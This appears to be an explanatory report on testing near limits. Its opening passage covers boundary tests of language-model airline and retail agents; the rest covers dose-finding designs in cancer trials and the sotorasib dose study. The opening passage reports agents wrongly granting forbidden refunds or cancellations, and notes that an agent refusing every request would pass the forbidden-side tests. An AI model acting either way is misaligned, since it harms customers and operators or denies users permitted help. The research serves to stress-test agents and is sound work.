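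AdaT2's tests were more often valid in this sense, but its lead in detecting faults is hard to interpret because it ran more than three times as many tests. AgentEval missed three of the airline faults mainly because only zero to three of its tests involved each of the rules in question, compared with 7 to 13 of AdaT2's. A larger set of AgentEval tests might have caught some of these faults. A simpler method, in which a language model wrote boundary tests directly from the conversations, found six of the airline faults with 126 tests but only one of the retail faults with 83.

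Each tool tested less than a quarter of its boundaries on both sides. This gap is serious because an agent that refused every request would pass all the tests on the forbidden side.

AdaT2 also found real faults in the unmodified agents. A human expert reviewed 15 failures on valid tests and confirmed that the agent was at fault in 12, nine of them in retail. Ten of the 12 came from altered tests, although there were about as many plain tests. Shifting requests across boundaries thus found faults that the plain tests, based on the agents' own account of their rules, mostly missed.

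A language model decided which tests were valid, and a human expert agreed with it on 85% of a sample of 60. There was only one set of tests per tool for each agent, so the researchers couldn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

### Tests that can be reset and tests that can't

Nobody could come to harm in any of these studies. Reid worked from records, and the other researchers ran programs on computers where a failure had no consequences. Each of AdaT2's tests starts a new conversation with the same invented customers and bookings. If the agent wrongly cancels a flight, the tester restores the booking by resetting the database. A failed test, like a passed one, takes only a few calls to a language model, so the tester can cross a forbidden line hundreds of times without first working out how much risk is acceptable. Boundary tests are good evidence that testers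 can learn a lot near a limit, but they can't show that the knowledge is worth harming someone, because the testers risked almost nothing to get it.

Lin and colleagues note that a refund or cancellation may be irreversible. On a live system, a tester therefore has to worry about successful tests as well as failures. Suppose an airline ran 300 boundary tests on its live agent, half with permitted requests and half with forbidden ones, and the agent wrongly granted 2% of the forbidden requests. The airline could expect three wrongful refunds or cancellations. The agent passes the permitted tests by doing what the customer asked, so those tests would change or cancel about 150 more bookings.

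Live tests can also interfere with one another. In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, a bank lets a customer increase the daily cash-machine limit only once within 24 hours. After one successful test, the same request is forbidden, so the tester has to wait a day or use another account to test a permitted increase again. With a reset, the tester can repeat the test immediately.

Repetition matters because language-model agents don't always respond to the same request in the same way. If an agent breaks a rule 2% of the time, a tester needs about 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. In a resettable copy, she can keep testing after the first failure to measure how often it happens. On the live system, she should stop at the first wrongful refund, so she would have only a rough idea of how often the agent fails.

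Some precautions make live tests safer but also less informative. A tester can ask the agent whether a change is allowed without requesting it. In one of Lin and colleagues' example tests, a customer asks whether one flight may be in economy and the other in business. A correct answer doesn't prove that the agent would refuse if the customer insisted. A tester can also use small sums, but not to check a rule for refunds above $500, since a boundary test of that rule has to ask for about $500. Testing on bookings the airline has made for its own staff protects customers better, but a cancelled seat may still go to someone else before anyone can restore it.

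Testing a copy is safest, provided the copy behaves like the original. The faults planted in AdaT2's experiment were all changes to written rules, which are easy to copy. A fault in how the agent works with a real payment system might not appear in a copy that only simulates payments. This is one reason some online services deliberately cause failures in their live systems.

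## Dose-finding designs compared by proof and simulation

Investigators in a drug trial have no copy of a patient that they can reset after each failure. Animal studies suggest a starting dose, but only human trials can show what people tolerate. Most drugs are first given to healthy volunteers. Many cancer drugs are too toxic for that, so investigators recruit patients with advanced cancer, who often have no standard treatment left. As Bartroff and Lai (2010) explain in *Approximate Dynamic Programming and Its Applications*, investigators in these trials have to accept some severe side effects to give the patients a chance of benefit.

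A *dose-finding design* is a rule for choosing the next patient's dose based on the results so far. Too high a dose may injure the patient, and too low a dose may waste what could be their last treatment. Statisticians compare designs by proving what would happen with an unlimited number of patients, or by simulating thousands of small trials.

### Three ways to choose the next dose

The oldest of the common designs, *3+3*, needs no statistics. Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016) give the rule in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*. Three patients take the lowest dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, three new patients take the next dose up. If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them has a toxicity. Once two patients at a dose have had a toxicity, the trial stops and the investigators declare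 the next lower dose the maximum tolerated dose. In some versions, they first check that six patients have taken that lower dose.

If each patient has a chance p of toxicity, the chance of moving up is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵.

Under the 3+3 rule, a dose has a 91% chance of passing if its toxicity rate is 10%, 49% if the rate is 30%, and 17% if it is 50%. The rule uses only the last three or six results and does not let investigators choose a target toxicity rate. Bartroff and Lai think its implicit target is one third, while Ananthakrishnan and colleagues put it at about 20%.

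The *continual reassessment method*, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed in 1990, uses all the results. Before the trial, statisticians guess the toxicity rate at each dose. A common version then raises every guess to the same power θ, which it re-estimates after each patient or group. The next patient gets the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target.

*Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (Oron and Hoff, 2012) describes a trial of this kind, with a target toxicity rate of 30% and guesses of 5%, 20%, 40% and 80% for its four doses. If θ were 0.7, the estimates would be 12%, 32%, 53% and 86%, and the next patient would get the second dose. If θ were 1.5, the estimates would be 1%, 9%, 25% and 72%, and the next patient would get the third. In the actual trial, the first four patients had no toxicity at the two lowest doses. The remaining 23 all took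 the third dose, and seven of them (30%) had a dose-limiting toxicity.

*Escalation with overdose control* (EWOC), which Babb, Rogatko and Zacks published in 1998, adds a margin of safety. *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010) describes the method. The statisticians start with a *prior*, a probability distribution for their beliefs about the maximum tolerated dose before the trial, and update it after each result. The next patient gets the dose whose probability of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose equals a chosen bound, often 0.25. A bound of 0.25 is the best choice for someone who considers an overdose three times as bad as an underdose of the same size. For any bound, the ratio of overdose harm to underdose harm is (1 − bound)/bound.

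In a simulated trial in Wheeler (2016), *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control*, the permitted doses ran from 140 to 425 mg per square metre of body surface, and the true maximum tolerated dose was 300. The prior was uniform over that range. The first patient got 140. When that caused no toxicity, the second got 211, a quarter of the way up the range, and the next three got 243, 261 and 276. The increases kept shrinking until the eleventh patient had a toxicity at 336, and the twelfth got 320.

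A simpler calculation for a single dose shows what the bound does. Suppose that the target is 30%, the bound is 0.25, and the prior treats every toxicity rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After six patients without a toxicity, the probability that the true rate is above 30% is 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, so the next patient may take this dose. After one toxicity in six patients, it is

0.7⁷ + 7 × 0.3 × 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.33,

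so the next patient may not. Yet only 17% of the patients have had a toxicity, and the average of the updated distribution is 25%, still below the target. A design that relied on this average would allow the dose, and 3+3 would even move up to the next one.

Before anyone has taken a dose, the probability that it is too toxic is 0.7, so applying the rule to each dose separately would never let the trial start. EWOC avoids this with a model that links the doses, so good results at one dose lower the estimated risk of the next. Its protection therefore depends on the quality of the model and the prior.

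### Why always giving the best estimate can fail

Both the reassessment method and EWOC are designed to give each patient the best dose according to what is known at the time. In *The Treatment Versus Experimentation Dilemma in Dose-finding Studies*, Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2010) prove that this can prevent a trial from ever finding the right dose. They assume a fixed list of doses and a toxicity rate that rises with dose in some unknown way, and define the right dose as the one whose rate is closest to the target. They show that no design is guaranteed, for every such curve, to settle on the right dose and give it to all later patients.

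The proof compares two curves that differ at a single dose. Suppose the target is 30% and four doses have toxicity rates of 10%, 20%, 45% and 60%, so the second dose is the right one. If the third dose had a rate of 30% instead of 45%, the third would be right. A design that is certain to settle on the second dose when the first curve is true must, after some early set of results, have a chance of giving the second dose to every later patient. But the same early results can occur when the other curve is true. For example, two or more toxicities among the first three patients on the third dose have a probability of 43% if its rate is 45%, and 22% if its rate is 30%. If every later patient then gets the second dose, no later result can reveal the mistake, because that dose has the same toxicity rate on both curves.

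A design that always gives the dose it currently estimates to be best cannot guarantee that its estimate will settle on the right dose. If it could, the doses it gives would also be certain to settle there, which this theorem shows is impossible.

Azriel and colleagues' remedy is to keep testing the doses on both sides of the target. In a method they adapt from Mukerjee (1981), patients enter in pairs. One gets a dose with an estimated rate at or below the target, and the other gets the next dose up, whose estimate is at or above it. Since both doses keep producing results, the estimates for both eventually become accurate. The design ends up alternating between the two doses around the target. One of them is the right dose, but half of the patients then get the other, no matter how long the trial lasts.

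A randomised version experiments on fewer patients. The kth time the same two doses come up, the patient has a 1/k chance of getting the one currently judged wrong. Over 1,000 patients, only about 7.5 would get that dose on average, and each tenfold increase in patients adds about 2.3 more. Because the total never stops growing, the design can correct an error. If the right dose is the higher of the two, patients given the other one are underdosed rather than exposed to a risk above the limit.

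Supporters of the reassessment method can reply that the theorem assumes too little about toxicity. In the version with a single unknown number θ, results at one dose determine the whole curve, so a trial that stays at that dose can still learn about the others. This works if the real curve has roughly the assumed shape. With two unknown numbers the problem returns, because the toxicity rate at one dose can't determine both. Tighiouart and Rogatko cite a proof that EWOC finds the right dose under a one-number model, but in more than ten years none of the clinical researchers they worked with chose such a model, because they were too unsure about the risk at the starting dose.

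According to Oron and Hoff, best-estimate designs can generally be guaranteed only to end up within an interval around the target toxicity rate, and that interval may contain several doses. That might satisfy a doctor who considers toxicity rates of 18% and 23% equally acceptable. The guarantee assumes an unlimited number of patients, so it is little help in predicting how a design will perform in a trial with 30.

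Azriel and colleagues therefore simulated small trials, 10,000 for each combination of design, curve and target. The toxicity rates were 7%, 11%, 23%, 43%, 84% and 98% on the steep curve and 10%, 13%, 15%, 17%, 25% and 30% on the flat one.

| Curve and target | Right dose found after 20 patients: reassessment | Same: pairs | Right dose found after 50 patients: reassessment | Same: pairs | Share of the 50 given the right dose: reassessment | Same: pairs |
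| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat, 20% | 21% | 26% | 27% | 34% | 21% | 24% |
| Flat, 22% | 23% | 24% | 26% | 33% | 22% | 27% |
| Steep, 20% | 42% | 46% | 59% | 62% | 44% | 38% |
| Steep, 30% | 51% | 49% | 65% | 63% | 51% | 37% |

On the flat curve, no design found the right dose more than about a third of the time with 50 patients or fewer. On the steep curve, most designs found it more than half the time with 30 or more patients. The pairs did better than the reassessment method on the flat curve. On the steep curve they were about as accurate, but gave the right dose to fewer patients. So the extra experimentation helped where the reassessment method's model fitted badly, and otherwise its main effect was that fewer patients got the best dose.

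A wrong answer on the flat curve is also less serious, because three of the six doses are within five percentage points of the 20% target. The paper names the third dose as the right one there, although by its own definition the fourth, at 17%, is closer. This may be only a labelling error, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figures for that curve.

Other simulations gave similar results. *A dose-finding design for phase I clinical trials* (Xu, Zhang and Mu, 2022) gives a success rate of 30% to 80% for current designs with 30 patients, depending on the conditions. The software paper *GUIP1* reports 1,000 simulated trials of the reassessment method with 25 patients each. Of these trials, 45.5% ended at the right dose, and 29% of patients took a dose above it.

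### Adding a little learning to each dose

Bartroff and Lai look for a compromise between treating the current patient and learning for later ones. They calculate a treatment dose, usually from EWOC, and a learning dose, which would reveal the most about how steeply toxicity rises. The patient gets a mixture:

dose = (1 − ε) × treatment dose + ε × learning dose.

If the treatment dose is 220, the learning dose is 300 and ε is 0.1, the patient gets 228.

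The researchers choose ε to minimise the expected loss from giving each patient too much or too little, plus the squared error of the final estimate. Doing this exactly would mean working through every possible future of the trial, so they use an approximation called *rollout*. For each possible next dose, a computer simulates the rest of the trial with EWOC setting all later doses, then picks the dose with the lowest average total. One simulated trial of 24 patients took 49 minutes on their computer, so they fitted a simple formula for ε to the rollout's choices, which cut the time to 0.4 seconds.

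For a trial of ten patients, the formula set ε at nearly 0.12 at the start and lowered it towards 0.10 as uncertainty about the maximum tolerated dose decreased. Repeating the procedure with this mixture in place of EWOC gave a new formula, in which ε started at 0.22 and fell to zero once the uncertainty had dropped by about a quarter. The new formula led to a lower total loss than the first and to overdoses in 28% of patients instead of 38%, so experimenting more at the beginning and then stopping was better for the patients than experimenting a little throughout.

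The main comparison used 2,000 simulated trials per design, each with 24 patients and a target of one third. "Overdosed" means given any dose above the true maximum tolerated dose.

| Design | Typical error of the final estimate, as a share of the dose range | Patients with a dose-limiting toxicity | Patients overdosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reassessment method | 11.8% | 36.4% | 62.7% |
| EWOC | 13.8% | 26.2% | 19.7% |
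| Rollout of EWOC | 12.6% | 27.7% | 29.2% |
| Mixture | 12.8% | 24.7% | 23.5% |
| Learning dose only | 12.6% | 23.4% | 12.4% |
| 3+3 with 10 dose levels | 13.8% | 17.1% | 0.9% |
| 3+3 with 20 dose levels | 16.1% | 14.1% | 0.8% |

The reassessment method had the smallest error, but the standard errors of these figures are between two and three percentage points, so the table can't rank the designs by accuracy. The differences in toxicity are much clearer. For every 100 patients, the reassessment method caused about ten more dose-limiting toxicities than EWOC, without a demonstrable gain in accuracy. The 3+3 trials were the least toxic but kept many patients at doses too low to be likely to help, especially when there were 20 dose levels. Giving only the learning dose overdosed few patients, but its total loss was nearly twice that of the mixture, so many patients must have received doses far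 from the right one.

These results assume that the maximum tolerated dose is drawn from the prior. The researchers also fixed it near the bottom of the range, where the prior gave only a 15% chance that it would be that low or lower. EWOC then overdosed 46% of patients, despite its 25% bound, because the bound holds only on average over the prior, not for each drug. The mixture overdosed 42%, the rollout 39% and the reassessment method 65%. When the first six patients went through a cautious stage similar to 3+3, the rollout's overdose rate fell to 33% and its final error hardly changed.

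*Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (Bartroff and Lai, 2011) proposes a simpler method, which chooses the dose that minimises the patient's own expected loss plus a weight times the expected loss of one later patient, who will benefit from the result. With a weight of 4, 29% of simulated patients had a dose-limiting toxicity and 27% were overdosed, compared with 34% and 37% under a version of EWOC with a rising bound. Giving more weight to learning was therefore associated with less harm. But about one time in seven, the method raised the dose after a toxicity or lowered it after a good result, which a doctor might find hard to justify to the next patient.

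The paper also reports better accuracy for the new method, but these figures are hard to trust. Three of the method's printed errors are smaller than the corresponding bias, which is impossible because the error includes the bias.

An overdose rate may be a poor measure of harm. In one of the paper's test cases, the toxicity rate was 30% at the lowest dose and rose slowly with dose. With a weight of 1, the new method overdosed 89% of patients, but only 36% had a dose-limiting toxicity, barely more than the target of 33%.

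### EWOC, reassessment and a bound that rises

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compared eleven designs with a target toxicity rate of 20%. EWOC overdosed more patients than the reassessment method, the opposite of what Bartroff and Lai found. The three dose-toxicity curves in their simulations differed mainly in how far the toxicity rates of neighbouring doses were from the target.

| Toxicity just below, at and just above the right dose | 3+3: right dose found | 3+3: overdosed | Reassessment: right dose found | Reassessment: overdosed | EWOC: right dose found | EWOC: overdosed |
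| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4%, 20%, 71% | 68% | 18% | 76% | 9% | 70% | 12% |
| 6%, 20%, 42% | 49% | 23% | 74% | 15% | 57% | 30% |
| 9%, 20%, 34% | 37% | 24% | 54% | 16% | 40% | 36% |

The two papers used the same name for different procedures, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Bartroff and Lai's reassessment method could choose any dose in the range and aimed at the average of the distribution for the maximum tolerated dose. The later paper's version chose from a list, couldn't skip untested doses and typically picked a dose just below its estimate. These precautions may protect patients as much as a formal bound does. The comparison with 3+3 is also uneven because a typical 3+3 trial had 12 to 15 patients, while the other two designs had 21 to 24.

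A fixed bound of 0.25 keeps doses low even after investigators have learned a lot, so many trials start with a low bound and raise it to 0.5. At 0.5, the design penalizes an overdose no more than an equally large underdose. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe a trial of this kind that began in 1999, with doses ranging from 60 to 600 mg per square metre and a bound that rose from 0.3 to 0.5. After 33 patients, the recommended dose was 328 mg per square metre, but the 95% interval for the maximum tolerated dose still ran from 161 to 536, about 70% of the width of the original range.

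If the bound rises just after a patient has a toxicity, the next patient may get a higher dose than the one that caused it, even though the toxicity lowers the estimate of the maximum tolerated dose. Statisticians call such a step *incoherent*. Wheeler proves that it can happen and shows that a smaller rise is enough to cause it later in a trial, when each new result moves the estimate less. In his simulated trial, the bound would have had to jump from 0.25 to 0.50 to cause an incoherent step after a toxicity in the second patient, but a rise to 0.30 would have been enough after a toxicity in the 24th. Real trials have raised the bound in steps of 0.05.

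In *Toxicity-dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017) measured the benefits and risks of rising bounds by simulating 1,000 trials of 40 patients for each of ten toxicity curves. A fixed bound caused the fewest toxicities but usually gave a less accurate final dose. The exception was a curve that started at 30% toxicity and rose slowly, where the fixed bound did better. Incoherent steps followed fewer than one in 200 increases in the bound. These steps averaged 3.5 mg per square metre when any dose was allowed, but each was 50 mg per square metre when there were six fixed levels.

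One solution is to raise the bound only after a patient has no toxicity. This lets investigators take more risk as they learn, while ruling out incoherent steps, in which the dose is increased in response to a toxicity. In a 40-patient trial with a target toxicity rate of one third, the bound reaches 0.5 after about 20 patients on average. The final doses were about as accurate as with the other rising bounds.

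### What a simulated trial leaves out

Most of these figures are averages over thousands of trials, but investigators run only one. Oron and Hoff simulated trials of 32 patients and found that, under best-estimate designs, the number of patients treated at the right dose varied greatly from trial to trial. Putting the same simulated patients in a different order could change the result considerably, because these designs tend to settle on a dose early and the first few patients have a large influence. A trial may therefore stay at the wrong dose while appearing to have found the right one.

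Oron and Hoff got steadier results from *up-and-down designs*, which move one level at a time according to the latest results. A simple version treats two patients at a time and moves up if neither has a toxicity and down otherwise. It hovers around the dose at which half of pairs have no toxicity, a toxicity rate of 29% per patient, so it keeps testing doses on both sides of the target, much as Azriel and colleagues recommend. On average it found the right dose about as often as the more complicated designs. Oron and Flournoy (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Up-and-Down*, though Oron has long worked on these designs and is not a neutral judge.

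Investigators also depart from the rules. In one trial that Oron and Hoff describe, six patients had no toxicity at the third of six dose levels, and the investigators jumped straight to the sixth. Three of the next four patients had a dose-limiting toxicity. The trial went back to the fourth level, where five of six patients had one, and then to the third, where three of six did. In all, 11 of the 22 patients had a dose-limiting toxicity, against a target of 30%. The investigators recommended the third level, although the model's final calculation favoured the second, which no patient had received. In another trial, two patients in a row had toxicities at 25 mg, and the reassessment method recommended 40 mg for the next patient. The investigators stopped the trial and replaced the model.

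Simulated patients usually differ only by chance, whereas some real groups tolerate a drug much worse than others. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe a trial with 39 patients and a target rate of 20% for dose-limiting toxicity. Six patients (15%) had such a toxicity, but four of them were among the 11 with kidney cancer, a rate of 36%, compared with two of the other 28. The design had adjusted doses for the level of a certain antibody in the blood but not for the type of cancer. It overdosed the patients with kidney cancer and underdosed the rest, while the overall rate stayed within the limit.

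The simulations also count patients rather than weeks. Doctors usually watch for toxicity for one treatment cycle of three to six weeks. Treating 24 patients one after another would take at least 72 weeks, while treating them in groups of three would take at least 24. A design that yields more information per patient may therefore take longer to find the dose. EWOC can be used to choose a dose before all earlier results are in, but the choice is then based on less information.

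These programs record a dose-limiting toxicity only as present or absent, so a treatable drop in blood cells counts the same as a death. *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2024) extends EWOC to raise the dose more slowly after a moderate side effect. But no simulation can reveal a kind of harm that its programmers didn't include, such as the brain injuries in a 2016 drug trial in Rennes, France, or show how many patients a drug will help. The programs assume that the maximum tolerated dose is worth finding, and only the records of real trials can show how many patients died or had their tumours shrink during the search.

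## What happened to patients in early cancer trials

Dose-finding trials are *phase 1* trials, in which investigators establish how much of a drug people can tolerate. Phase 2 trials then test more thoroughly whether the drug works. Reviews of phase 1 trials count the patients who died of the treatment and those who had a *response*, meaning their tumours disappeared or shrank by a set amount. They also count severe (grade 3) and life-threatening (grade 4) side effects.

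### Responses, deaths and serious side effects

*Risks and benefits of phase 1 oncology trials, 1991 through 2002* (Horstmann, McCabe and colleagues, 2005) reviewed early adult trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute. *Early drug development in solid tumours* (Chihara, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analysed the institute's records of patients with solid tumours from 2000 to 2019. *Revisiting Risk and Benefit in Early Oncology Trials* (Mackley, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) collected reports published between 2015 and 2018 on trials that tested one targeted drug at a time. Targeted drugs act on particular molecules involved in a cancer.

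| Review | Trials | Patients | Response rate | Treatment-related deaths | Serious side effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horstmann and colleagues | 460 | 11,935 | 10.6% | 0.49% | 14.3% had a grade 4 event (3,465 patients with data) |
| Chihara and colleagues | 465 | 13,847 | 12.2% | 0.7% | 16.9% had a grade 3–4 shortage of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell |
| Mackley and colleagues | 158 | 6,707 | 6.4% | 0.0% | 13.2% had a grade 3–4 event |

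In the second review, 93 patients died from causes investigators linked to the treatment, or one for every five trials. The third review's 0.0% is a rounded estimate, and its upper limit of 0.1% would be about seven deaths.

The response rate depended heavily on the kind of trial. Horstmann and colleagues found a rate of 4.4% in "classic" trials of a single experimental chemotherapy drug, but 17.8% in trials that included at least one approved cancer drug. Chihara and colleagues found 3.5% for single drugs and 15.8% for combinations. Among the targeted drugs, the rate was 12.0% in trials that selected patients by a biological marker of their tumour and 4.9% in the others.

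Response rates also varied by type of cancer. In the institute's trials of 2013 to 2019, 28% of patients with bladder cancer responded, compared with 1.4% of those with pancreatic cancer. Across all solid tumours, the response rate rose from 9.6% in 2000–2005 to 18.0% in 2013–2019.

It is less clear whether the trials became safer. *Early Phase Clinical Trials Are Significantly Safer*, a summary from the National Cancer Institute, describes a study of 213 trials in which the share of patients who died from the experimental drug fell from 1.1% in 1991–1994 to 0.06% in 1999–2002. But Horstmann and colleagues found that the rate for 1991–2002 was close to the 0.5% in earlier reviews, and Chihara and colleagues found no significant change after 2000.

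### Why the averages are hard to interpret

None of these reviews has a comparison group, so we can't tell from them whether taking part in a trial lengthened or shortened patients' lives. Chihara and colleagues report that 1,111 patients, or 8.0%, died during their trial from any cause, mostly because their cancer progressed. The investigators had to judge whether a drug had caused each death, which is difficult when the patient was already dying of cancer. If treatment had caused one in ten of the 1,018 deaths that they didn't link to it, the rate of treatment-related death would be 1.4% instead of 0.7%.

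The patients were also unusually fit for people with advanced cancer. Of those with a recorded fitness score, 94% were in the two best categories. The rate of treatment-related death was 1.3% among patients with low levels of the blood protein albumin, a sign of poor health, and 0.5% among the rest. Investigators can therefore make a drug look safer by enrolling healthier people.

The response rates are also uncertain because a third of the patients in Chihara and colleagues' review had no recorded response assessment. If none of them responded, the overall rate would be 8.2% instead of 12.2%. The increase over time is hard to attribute to better trials because the drugs also changed. By the end of the period, about a third of the trials used checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack tumours. In combination trials, an established drug may have produced some of the responses.

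Averages across all patients also give more weight to promising drugs, because investigators enlarge the trials in which patients respond. In *Relationship Between Response and Dose in Published, Contemporary Phase I Oncology Trials*, Hazim, Mills and colleagues (2020) found that 1,040 of 7,330 patients responded, about 14%, but the median trial's response rate was only 5%. The median is a better guide for someone about to join a trial of an unknown drug.

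None of the reviewers compared trials by how much toxicity the investigators had decided to accept, which is the most important gap for the question of whether to work close to a limit. Most of the trials in Chihara and colleagues' review used the 3+3 design, which has no explicit target for toxicity. The reviews measure what happened to patients in phase 1 trials, but they can't show whether investigators would have found a good dose sooner by accepting more toxicity.

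### What later patients gained

One way to judge the value of the information from phase 1 trials is to look at how patients fare in phase 2. According to Healio's *1 in 6 patients in phase 2 cancer trials receive therapies* (2025), 16.2% of patients in a sample of phase 2 trials received a treatment that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later approved. Kimmelman, one of the researchers, had expected about one in ten. According to MDedge, his team concluded that phase 1 trials protect later patients well from unsafe and ineffective treatments.

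This probably gives phase 1 too much credit. The researchers counted a treatment as approved only if the drug, the dose and the type of cancer all matched. Many phase 1 patients don't meet that definition simply because they take doses that investigators test before settling on the final one. Only 9.3% of phase 2 patients had a treatment that was approved and also brought a substantial clinical benefit.

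A more direct way to judge a phase 1 dose is to check whether regulators still question it after approval. *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents* cites a study of 165 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2022. For 29 of them (17.6%), the FDA required the company to study lower or alternative doses after approval. Companies took about five years to meet such requirements, and meanwhile patients were taking doses that the FDA had doubts about.

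### Where the target toxicity rate comes from

Designs such as the continual reassessment method require a target rate of dose-limiting toxicity, most commonly 25%. The usual range of 20% to 30% comes partly from the 3+3 rule, a convenient procedure that was not based on how much toxicity a patient would accept for a given chance of benefit.

Frankel, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Untenable dosing*, argue that investigators rarely justify their target rate of severe toxicity. They surveyed 78 cancer doctors, most of whom had led a phase 1 trial. Eighty-seven percent preferred a dose that causes severe toxicity in only 5% to 10% of patients. A majority said that standard outpatient treatments cause severe toxicity in no more than 10% of patients in the first cycle. A trial that finds the dose that causes severe toxicity in 25% of patients may therefore recommend one that doctors consider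 too toxic for ordinary use.

The survey also casts doubt on whether there is one such dose. In response to an example, 62% of the doctors said they would change which patients they enrol after seeing toxicities. Suppose a dose causes dose-limiting toxicity in 35% of frail patients and 15% of fit ones. If investigators enrol equal numbers of both, the overall rate is 25%. If they then enrol only fit patients, the rate drops to 15% and the design recommends a higher dose, which may be dangerous for the frail patients who take the drug later.

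The doctors' preference doesn't settle what the target should be, since the survey didn't include patients. Of the doctors, 78% also thought higher toxicity is acceptable when a cure is more likely, which supports choosing a separate target for each disease and drug. Frankel and colleagues would allow designs with a target rate only when investigators can justify the rate and explain how it relates to the phase 2 dose.

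### When the highest tolerable dose is the wrong goal

Researchers who set a target toxicity rate assume that patients benefit from taking as much of a drug as they can tolerate. This made sense for older chemotherapy, which kills dividing cells, because higher doses generally killed more of the tumour. Many targeted drugs instead block a particular protein, and once they have blocked nearly all of it, a higher dose adds little benefit.

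In the simplest model of binding, a drug at concentration C occupies a share C/(C + K) of its target, where K is the concentration that occupies half. At 19 times K, the drug occupies 95% of its target, and doubling the concentration raises this only to 97.4%. But if the drug also binds a protein in healthy tissue 100 times less tightly, the same doubling raises the share of that protein occupied from 16% to 28%, so the patient gets almost no extra effect on the tumour and considerably more of the unwanted effect.

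Lasting side effects, which the usual definition of dose-limiting toxicity largely misses, also matter more with targeted drugs. Patients may take these drugs for years, and even a mild side effect can eventually make them stop taking a drug that was working.

In 2021 the FDA started an initiative to change how companies choose doses. Its *Project Optimus* page says the old approach too often leaves doses of targeted drugs poorly understood when the main trials begin. The agency's current guidance, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), advises companies to compare several doses before applying for approval, preferably by assigning patients to them at random. Besides tumour responses, these trials should measure how often patients interrupt or stop treatment and what side effects patients themselves report. The guidance also asks companies to decide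 in advance what to do if a dose proves too toxic, such as closing that part of the trial.

The guidance isn't binding, but the FDA says it can put a trial on hold if a poorly justified dose exposes patients to unreasonable risk. It also says that being in a fast-track programme doesn't justify skipping the work of justifying a dose. *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, which discusses the agency's 2026 draft guidance on statistical methods, treats the 2024 document as the current guidance on doses.

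### Sotorasib at 960 and 240 milligrams

Amgen's drug sotorasib treats lung cancers with a certain mutation in the KRAS gene. Healio's *Improving dose optimization in oncology* (2021) explains that the drug's dose came from a phase 1 trial in which investigators raised the daily dose from 180 mg to 960 mg. None of the trial's 129 patients had a dose-limiting toxicity, so the investigators never found a maximum tolerated dose. They recommended the highest dose they had tried.

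The FDA approved 960 mg of sotorasib in May 2021 on the condition that Amgen compare it with 240 mg. In *Sotorasib, the Poster Child for Project Optimus*, Strohbehn, Lichter and Ratain had urged the agency to require tests of lower doses. They argue that any drug beyond the first 240 mg passes through the gut without entering the blood and probably causes unnecessary side effects there. In *Sotorasib (960 mg or 240 mg) once daily in patients*, Hochmair, Vermaelen and colleagues later found that 960 mg did put more drug into the blood than 240 mg, but only about 1.3 times as much.

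A trial of sotorasib randomly assigned 209 patients to 960 mg or 240 mg. The figures on side effects come from a conference report of the trial, *Sotorasib 960 mg versus 240 mg in pretreated KRAS G12C advanced NSCLC*.

| Outcome | 960 mg | 240 mg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response | 32.7% | 24.8% |
| Median time until the cancer progressed or the patient died | 5.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Median survival | 13.0 months | 11.7 months |
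| Treatment-related side effects of grade 3 or worse | 35.6% | 19.2% |
| Serious treatment-related side effects | 13.5% | 7.7% |
| Interrupted treatment or reduced the dose because of side effects | 39.4% | 22.1% |
| Deaths from side effects | 1 | 0 |

For every 100 patients, the higher dose led to about eight more responses and 16 more patients with side effects of grade 3 or worse. The toxicity figure is more reliable, with a rough 95% interval of 4 to 28 more patients, compared with 4 fewer to 20 more for responses. The researchers would have needed about 1,000 patients to reliably detect a difference of eight percentage points. The FDA's guidance doesn't require trials of that size, which keeps trials affordable but means that some will leave it unclear whether the higher dose is more effective.

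Amgen concluded in *LUMAKRAS® (sotorasib) Dose Comparison Study Results* that 960 mg has the better balance of benefit and risk, citing the response rate and survival. Ratain (2025) uses sotorasib in *Reducing Drug Toxicity and Costs Through Off-Label Dosing* as an example of a drug whose dose appears excessive. The approved dose is still 960 mg, according to AJMC's *Real-World Data Show Sotorasib Effective for NSCLC With KRAS Mutation*. One patient told KFF Health News that he was too weak to play golf. He wondered whether he would do better on a lower dose, but he kept taking eight pills a day because his doctor told him to.

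Phase 1 quickly showed that patients could tolerate 960 mg for a short time, but not whether they needed that much. This was harder to find out once the drug was on sale. The Cancer Letter's *RIP MTD* quotes Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's cancer centre, as saying that it is "very, very difficult to retrofit a lower dose" after the usual trials are over.

### Doses too low to help

Raising doses cautiously protects the first patients from toxicity, but it may also give them no chance of benefit. Simon, Freidlin and colleagues, in *Accelerated Titration Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials in Oncology*, observed that many phase 1 patients get chemotherapy at doses too low to have a biological effect. *Reprioritizing Risk and Benefit* (2019) argues on ethical grounds that most patients enrol in the hope of getting better, yet a trial that starts low and raises doses slowly ensures that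 some of them won't benefit even if the drug works. The paper recommends designs that improve patients' chances of benefiting while keeping the risk reasonable.

Hazim and colleagues' review gives an idea of what patients on low doses miss. It groups 2,506 patients by how their dose compared with the dose investigators eventually recommended for phase 2.

| Type of drug | Response at up to 40% of the recommended dose | At 41–80% | At 81–120% | Above 120% |
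| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All drugs | 12% | 17% | 23% | 29% |
| Targeted antibodies | 5% | 13% | 23% | 15% |
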